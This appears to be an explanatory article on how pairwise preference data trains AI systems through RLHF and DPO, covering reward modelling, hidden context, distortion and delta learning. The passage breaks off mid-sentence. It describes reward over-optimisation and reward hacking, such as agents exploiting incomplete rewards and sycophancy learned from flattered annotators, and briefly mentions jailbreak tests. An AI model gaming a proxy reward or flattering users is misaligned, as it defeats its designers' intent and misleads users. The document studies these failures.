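# Do pairwise preference datasets capture the intended objective? How chosen-versus-rejected data goes wrong and what happens when it is optimised

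## How comparisons become a training signal

Preference training is a family of methods that use comparisons to shape an AI system's behaviour. An annotator looks at a prompt or situation with two candidate actions and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Together, the prompt and its labelled candidates are called a preference pair. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until it favours actions like the chosen ones. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The action can be a written answer, a call to a software tool, or a second or two of a simulated robot's movement. The annotator can be a person or a language model, usually called an LLM judge in this role.

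The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that training optimises, which here is whatever objective is learned from the preference data. How closely the two match depends on several steps between the annotator's click and the finished system.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number the system learns to increase. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people care about have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often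 produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but this is difficult when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. People can still recognise the right behaviour when they see it.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The system fitted a reward function to the answers while an agent trained against that function, and new clips of the agent were sent back for comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, 700 human comparisons brought the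 agent nearly level with one trained on that reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level on human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons can also be easier for a model to learn from, though this depends on the task. When they tested both formats with synthetic labels, to rule out human inconsistency, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games.

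The method became famous through its use in language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the team used for supervised training. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The ranking dataset covered 33,000 training prompts. On the team's test prompts, annotators preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

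### One pair, from label to policy

In a prompt from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026), a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Response A sympathises, then suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing the one or two most important points. Response B tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Suppose the annotator picks A.

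The dataset keeps very little of that judgement. Some labelling interfaces record how strongly the annotator prefers A, on a five- or eight-point scale, but this is usually discarded and only the preferred answer is kept. The label is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be correct, or both wrong.

To get from labels to numbers, most systems assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each action has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

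P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A reward gap of 1 in A's favour means that annotators choose A about 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that they choose A. The reward scale has no absolute zero, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same.

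The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer the engineers replace with one that outputs a single number. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead.

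| Reward gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Annotators contradict each other and make mistakes, so the method for fitting a reward model has to allow for both. Christiano and colleagues let people declare two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, and dropped pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. This is about as well as one annotator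 predicts another, but the prediction is still wrong for about three pairs in ten.

The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The policy, which is the model that will actually talk to users, generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody lets this run unchecked. The standard objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

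The reference policy is the version of the model that training starts from. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference policy's. If a policy's typical responses have become a thousand times more likely than they were at the start, it has moved about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

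A small β greatly amplifies differences in reward. The policy that exactly maximises the objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the presentation example, the reward gap between A and B is 1. If the reference policy gives the two equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy favours A by odds of 2.7 to 1, which is exactly the annotators' 73%. If β is 0.1, the odds become e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost always chooses A even though annotators would prefer B 27% of the time. A small β amplifies any error in the score in the same way.

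### Leaving out the reward model

The exact solution also opens a shortcut, which Rafailov and colleagues named direct preference optimisation (DPO). If a reward function determines the best policy, one can run the equation backwards and read the reward off the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities two language models give to two known responses:

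loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

DPO gives a response a high implicit reward if the policy has become more likely to produce it than the reference model was. Training raises this reward for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities already define a score for every response, so training fits the policy directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty for straying from the reference model as built in through that model's probabilities, which appear in the denominators.

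DPO is attractive in practice because it doesn't require generating and scoring new text during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. But it still relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same labels, so it offers no protection against misleading labels.

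### Where preference training stands in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention given to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. It is now one of several components. Lambert identifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main area of innovation. In this method, a program checks the answer, so no one has to express a preference. For example, a script can check whether a model's answer for the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, and unit tests can check code.

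No such script exists for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has to be judged on clarity, completeness and tone. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes preferences as the tool for cases with no right answer. Developers of reasoning models still use a good deal of preference training for those cases. DeepSeek trained R1, the 2025 model that made the newer method popular, on checkable problems at large scale, then added a final stage that combined such problems with preference-based reward models. The two approaches also overlap, since a correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem make a good preference pair.

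It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the behaviour of today's frontier models comes from preference data, because the leading developers do not publish their full training methods. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is also unknown. Preference data probably matters most for tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically, which is also where mistaken labels are hardest to catch.

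### Three ways to miss the intended objective

The first possibility is that the labels reward the wrong thing. When training InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first, even when it conflicted with harmlessness, as when a user asks for something dangerous. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They knew about the mismatch, but avoiding it required design decisions that they left for later. A reward model that predicted every training label perfectly would have learned a priority its designers did not hold. Annotators' own biases can also distort the labels, for instance when they favour answers that flatter them, which is one source of sycophancy.

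A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In one version of their experiment on the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues used synthetic labels that followed the true score exactly, which ruled out annotator error. They gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, when the agent still played poorly, so the clips did not cover the situations a better player would reach. The reward model learned only part of the true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it settled into extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed the problem.

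The remaining failure is over-optimisation, where the learned score is roughly right but training optimises it too strongly. A reward model can rank ordinary responses well and still overrate a few strange ones, and a policy trained heavily to raise its score will tend to produce them. Past some point the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty to limit over-optimisation.

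Real cases do not always fit one category. The Pong agent inferred an incomplete rule, but only optimisation led it into situations where the missing part mattered. Separating the three causes is still useful because any of them can produce the same symptom, and the remedies differ. A chatbot that pads its answers, for example, could have any of the three problems. Annotators may have picked long answers because length impressed them, in which case the designers need better labels. Or annotators may have picked more complete answers that happened to be longer, and the reward model learned to reward length. In that case the labels are fine, but the data needs pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete. Or the reward model may track completeness well, with a small leftover bonus for length that did no harm until the policy had trained against it for a long time. A larger β or an earlier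 stop would then have been enough. The designers cannot tell which of these happened by reading the padded answers. They have to examine the labels, test the reward model on pairs where the longer answer is less complete, and measure true quality at several points during training.

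## What a choice between two actions reveals about the goal

Even honest and careful preference labels carry less information than they appear to. Each one records only that somebody picked A over B. To turn these records into a reward function, the standard method assumes that contradictory labels reveal how strongly people prefer A, that people judge an action by the reward it earns while they watch, and that all annotators have the same goal. Each assumption can fail without anyone making a careless mistake, and more data doesn't always help.

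### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute zero, and because the two candidates usually answer the same prompt, each prompt's scores can be shifted independently. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer to another would not change any predicted preference between answers to the same prompt. A legal summary that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1, or even good. This doesn't affect choices among answers to one prompt, but it matters when the system compares scores across situations, for example to decide whether its best answer is good enough to send. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and comparing across prompts would put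 their scores on a common scale. But annotators would then have to decide whether a summary is better as a summary than a poem is as a poem.

The fitted gap between two answers' scores depends only on how often annotators disagree about which is better. If 99 labels in 100 favour A, the gap is 4.6. If all 100 do, no finite gap fits, and training keeps pushing the scores apart until a regularisation term or the end of the run stops it. Suppose the rejected answer in one pair recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, and the rejected answer in another contains a spelling mistake. If every annotator picks the better answer both times, the two sets of labels are identical, so they don't show that the lethal dose is the worse error.

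In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a learner could recover about the reward from unlimited comparisons. They found that annotators who make mistakes reveal more than annotators who never do. If people err at exactly the rates the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and compare stretches of behaviour of every kind, the data determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. If people always pick the better stretch, the data determine only how the stretches rank. The learner then cannot tell the true reward from a rescaled version of it, and in some environments it cannot rule out more drastic distortions that keep the same ranking.

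When outcomes depend on chance, knowing which outcomes people prefer isn't enough to determine the best action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and it shouldn't. Annotators who compare the outcomes without error give the same labels in both cases, since winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing. Asking people to compare whole gambles would help, because Skalse and colleagues show that such choices determine how much better each outcome is, up to the choice of unit.

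The learner can recover the size of a reward difference from noisy choices only if the noise has the right form. Suppose a tired annotator answers at random one time in ten and otherwise picks the better action. The better action then wins 95% of comparisons, which gives a fitted gap of 2.9 whether it is slightly better or vastly better. These gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A beats B at 95% and B beats C at 95%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 99.7% of the time, but the annotator still picks A only 95% of the time, so no set of rewards fits all three rates exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on such details of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of a reward difference.

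In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that each annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses, and picks A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. With enough data, the fitted reward equals log p* plus a constant. The reward therefore summarises how people choose, and it measures how good a response is only to the extent that their choices do. They also treat the choice rule as an empirical question, and find that a wrong assumption about annotators can produce badly tuned policies.

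Real datasets also contain too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. In the data they cite, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A reward-modelling dataset typically contains each response once, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores requires a number that grows at least as fast as N log N. A reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, so a label on one response also helps estimate the scores of similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can approach the true reward differences, provided that the true reward varies smoothly enough with those features.

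The bound is weaker for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred. Mistaking a 50% preference for 50.5% changes the fitted reward gap by 0.02, but mistaking 99% for 99.5% changes it by 0.7, from 4.6 to 5.3. The reward model's estimate of the gap's size is therefore least reliable when one response is much better than the other.

Sun and colleagues reply that this often doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They call this order consistency and propose a simpler classifier that aims for it directly. Their argument works for a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, but it doesn't apply to training with a KL penalty, where the size of each gap determines how far the policy shifts. For example, if three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, are equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 1, the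 ideal policy gives the best answer 67% of the time. If the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4, the order is still correct but the policy gives the best answer 94% of the time. The exaggeration favours a good answer in this example, but when people legitimately disagree about which answer is best, it favours whichever one is slightly ahead.

### Judging what happened or judging the decision

In robotics and games, annotators usually watch a short clip from a longer task. The standard assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within it:

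P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(Σr(clip 1) − Σr(clip 2))

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by partial return. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

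Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the clip departs from the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret(clip) = V*(start) − [Σr(clip) + V*(end)]

V* of a situation is the most reward an agent could still collect from there. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to what it can still earn afterwards, so regret is the amount it has thrown away. It is zero for flawless behaviour and positive for anything else. People then prefer the clip with less regret:

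P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1))

When chance affects the outcome, the general version scores each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The two models can predict opposite choices. For example, a delivery robot might be four steps from a customer's door. It loses 1 in battery power for each step and 0 for standing still. The delivery is worth 20 if the robot walks straight there, and each moment of delay reduces that value by 1. At the start, the most the robot can earn is 20 − 4 = 16.

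| What the clip shows | Reward within the clip | Best reward still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the door | −1 | 17 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| One step away from the door | −1 | 13 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts that people prefer the step towards the door over standing still 27% of the time, while the regret model predicts 73%. If people do choose the step 73% of the time but the learning algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer that the reward for a step is 1 higher than for standing still, when it is actually 1 lower.

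Since only the gap between the two rewards is fixed, the algorithm might assign +0.5 to a step and −0.5 to standing still. If the clips never showed the robot walking away, the reward model may well give +0.5 to a step in any direction. The robot would then maximise its reward by pacing up and down the street, because every step earns 0.5 and reaching the door would end the task.

Adding clips of the robot walking away doesn't rule out scores that produce the wrong behaviour. Scores of 0, −1 and −4 for the three moves in the table fit the labels and make the robot go straight to the door. Scores of 3, 2 and −1 fit equally well, because the clips are the same length and adding 3 to every move raises their totals by the same amount. Under those scores, the robot walks to within one step of the door and stands there forever, scoring 2 at each moment. Completing the delivery would add only 3,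 because the annotators treat the last step as one more correct move.

Knox and colleagues show that this problem affects any task in which the agent can finish earlier or later. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in such a task, but it never changes people's choices if they judge by partial return. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1, changing the reward to +1 leaves every comparison the same but makes the agent avoid the goal. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same set of best policies as the true one, provided that the learning method models people's choices as based on regret.

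To find out how people actually judge, the researchers had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare pairs of clips showing a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties and bonuses along the way. The workers first learned these values as sums of money and practised driving, then judged 40 to 50 pairs each. Excluding those who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

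Regret predicted those preferences better than partial return, though neither model did very well. On held-out data, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to a typical probability for people's actual choices of 57% under regret and 54% under partial return. People also favoured clips that ended in a more promising situation when the difference in partial return was held constant.

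The regret model's advantage carried over to the trained agents when data was scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without that part it did worse than an agent that moved at random. The experiment covers one small task whose rules the subjects had just learned, so it is better evidence against partial return than for regret as a general account of human judgement. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which becomes less likely as the task exceeds their expertise.

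*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why partial return works in practice even if it describes people badly. When a learner that assumes partial return is trained on regret-based labels, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is the negative of the regret for each action. The best action in each situation has an advantage of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent that uses the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. It may even learn faster, because it doesn't have to work out the distant consequences of each action.

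Errors in the level cause the trouble, as with the robot at the door. If the agent can gain reward overall by going round in a circle, it will never stop, and if every circle loses reward, it will end the task as quickly as it can. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the learned advantage with picking the highest-scoring action in each situation, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated annotators. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was correctly predicted by whether the total reward around the best circle was positive or negative.

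They suggest adding clips in which the task is already over and nothing more happens, with a reward of 0. In the delivery example, an annotator who judges by regret would rate a correct step and a completed delivery equally, since neither wastes anything. The correct step would therefore also score 0, and the robot would go to the door. In the experiments, the extra clips brought the scores closer to the right level but did not fully correct them, and they still warn of arbitrary biases towards finishing or not finishing.

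For language models, a whole response counts as a clip with a single action. Developers usually train on each response as if the conversation ended there, so they don't have to consider when to stop. Knox and colleagues argue that the score still makes more sense as an advantage than as a partial return. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, but a thoughtful annotator may prefer it because of the answer it leads to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard training method for language models follows from either reading, and that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to use. The difference would matter if a developer added up scores over a whole conversation, since a positive average score would reward keeping the user talking.

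### When annotators want different things

So far, we have taken a 73% majority for A to mean that annotators are all alike and each picks A 73% of the time. It could equally mean that 73% of annotators are certain of A and 27% are certain of B. Once the labels are pooled anonymously, the reward model gets the same numbers either way. For example, we can't tell from the agreement rate among the InstructGPT annotators how much of their disagreement was error and how much came from real differences in what they wanted.

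The distinction matters when some people have more at stake than others. Suppose 60% of annotators gain 0.1 from response A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 1.0 from B and nothing from A. Everyone picks the response that benefits them, so A gets 60% of the labels and the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A. But the average person gains 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from A and 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 from B. With β at 0.1, a policy that initially gives each response half the time ends up giving A 98% of the time, and the average user gains less than a fifth of what they would if it always gave B.

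Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for missing information that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so training removes information that the poorer students badly need. Hidden context can also be the instructions an annotator received. One widely used dataset from Anthropic combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both has no input showing which criterion produced each label.

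Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare every pair of alternatives equally often, standard reward modelling settles such conflicts by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives, and the fitted rewards rank responses in that order.

Under Borda count, the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose a response C is added to the example, and the 60% rank the three A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A still beats B by 60 to 40, and beats C by the same margin, for an average of 60%. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model now puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Here the result is better for the average person, but other additions to the pool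 would make it worse.

It also lets annotators who understand the system gain influence by lying about their preferences. This is a well-known weakness of Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it applies to preference training too. If the majority in the example pretend to like C more than B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first again.

Pooled labels can still be useful when hidden context affects all responses in the same way, like random noise of the same kind added to each. The fitted reward then generally ranks responses by average utility. When hidden context affects some responses more than others, as with the Pell Grant, the fitted reward can rank them wrongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also point out that average utility isn't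 always what designers should want, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, and catering to them could be dangerous.

### How much average utility is lost

The 60/40 example assumes that people choose decisively even when little is at stake. If their choices are less consistent when the difference is small, the labels also reflect how strongly they prefer one option. If each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, they choose A over B with probability σ(k × their utility difference), where k measures how decisive people are. With k = 1, members of the majority pick A only 52% of the time because their preference is slight, while members of the minority pick B 73% of the time. B then wins 58% of all labels, and the reward model correctly ranks it above A. At k = 10, B still wins 56%. At k = 20, members of the majority pick A 88% of the time despite their slight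 preference, and A wins 53% of all labels.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model, with utilities between 0 and 1, to measure the distortion of a training method. Distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that in some population users get, on average, a fifth of the utility they could have had.

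If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

for a large number of alternatives. The proof builds a population in which a small minority gains 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gains a tiny amount from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons. The special response is far better on average, but the labels look like coin tosses and no algorithm can find it. This is possible because the logistic curve flattens out, so someone who gains ten times as much from a response is less than ten times as likely to tip the vote.

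For standard reward modelling with no KL limit, the worst case is somewhere between that bound and its square.

| Decisiveness k | Minimum distortion of any method | Maximum distortion of standard reward modelling, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

A KL limit, which is meant to keep training safe, can make the worst case much worse. Suppose annotators often compare X and Y with Z, but rarely compare X with Y. In a divided population, a single set of scores may be unable to match all three win rates, so the fit favours the common comparisons and is less accurate on X against Y. If the reference policy almost never produces Z, the KL limit leaves the trained policy to choose between X and Y, where the scores are wrong. In constructions like this, the distortion of RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with k, and for some ways of sampling the pairs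 it has no upper limit.

These are worst-case results for populations designed to be difficult, so they don't show how much utility a typical dataset loses. The exponential result also holds only when the compared responses differ greatly from what the reference policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. The minimum distortion is harder to dismiss, since it applies to every method and doesn't shrink with more users.

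### Proposed remedies and their costs

Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which works with win rates directly instead of compressing them into scores. It searches for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion matches the minimum in the formula above, whatever the KL limit and however the developers sample the pairs. This greatly improves on the exponential worst case, but because NLHF relies on head-to-head wins, it still follows a decisive majority and also chooses A in the 60/40 example with k = 20.

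Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another spreads probability over a set of possible values. A wide range suggests that people disagreed about similar responses. The method also measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in utility the visible text explains. On the Anthropic dataset, the mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. It detected the conflict between the two sets of labels without any information about which set each label came from.

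The researchers then tested whether the extra information could make a reward model safer. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse model in the last row scores each response by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
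|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk aversion cut the failures by almost half compared with the standard model and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Without it, the distributional model did worse than the standard one, so the benefit comes from avoiding contested answers. This suits jailbreaks, where disagreement is a sign of danger, but could do harm where a minority needs the contested answer. The test covered only the reward models' rankings and didn't train a chatbot on them.

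Where designers know what the hidden context is, they can record it. For example, separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness let them choose the balance openly, but this doesn't help when two annotators read the same instructions differently and nobody notices. Designers can also ask for ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's utilities recovers the average utility even with hidden context, but people's scores are less consistent than their comparisons.

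The most direct solution is to fit a separate model for each annotator, or for each group of similar annotators. Gölz and colleagues observe that if one person compared the same responses many times, a Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and a designer with everyone's utilities could pick the response with the highest average. This takes many comparisons from each identified person, whereas a typical user may give one label anonymously. The utilities must also be on a common scale. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone is equally decisive, but people vary, and the fit can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal from someone who simply answers consistently. Averaging the fitted utilities would therefore give the consistent person more influence.

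## How the choice of candidate responses biases the data

The choice of candidate responses limits what a reward model can learn from the labels. Suppose the model scores a response by adding up weighted features, such as correctness and politeness. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so if both responses are equally polite, the politeness terms cancel. The model therefore learns nothing about politeness from such pairs, however careful the annotators are. But any feature that regularly differs between chosen and rejected responses can affect the learned reward, even if no annotator cared about it.

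### Where the two responses come from

Developers often build preference datasets by having one model answer the same prompt several times and a reward model pick the best and worst answers. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, distinguish this method from pairing answers from different models. With different models, a reward model or an LLM judge can compare the two answers, or the developers can always mark the stronger model's answer as chosen without looking at it.

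The developers of Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training language models, had a range of strong models answer 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o as a judge to score the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that the scoring cost about $10,000 and asked whether it was necessary.

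The delta learning hypothesis is that a preference pair can improve a model even when neither response is better than what the model already writes, as long as the chosen response beats the rejected one in some informative way. The first test used a simple feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, used 5.9 headings on average before training.

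| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it used, as expected. But training it with DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two made it turn nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit.

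Delta learning also works for general ability, though the gains are much smaller. Geng and colleagues took the popular preference dataset UltraFeedback and kept only answers from models weaker than the ones they were training. Supervised training on the chosen answers lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5. They then rebuilt the Tülu 3 dataset without a judge, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to generate every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion-parameter version to generate every rejected one. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

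*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the method also works for mathematical reasoning. Pairs from two small models, labelled only by model size, did about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. When a stronger model wrote the chosen solutions, science and coding results improved further, but maths scores barely changed.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had one model write both solutions and varied which were correct. Even training on pairs that favoured incorrect solutions over correct ones raised maths accuracy above the starting 71.1%. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. The result could also mean that part of the gain doesn't depend on which response the label favours.

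Labelling the larger model's response as the better one is unreliable for individual pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked such labels against known correct answers, which could separate the two responses in only about one pair in five. Among those pairs, the larger model's response was better 84.5–89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, where a model acts over several steps, but only 66–67% of the time on reasoning tasks. In one case, training a stronger model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family made the stronger model worse.

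### How a fixed pair of generators creates a shortcut

Two models differ in style as well as ability, and a fixed label attaches to all of these differences. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well someone could guess the label from a single spurious feature, such as bullet points. Suppose the model that writes every chosen response uses bullet points with probability p_c, and the model that writes every rejected response uses them with probability p_r. The guesser picks the response with bullet points, and tosses a coin if both responses have them or neither does. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

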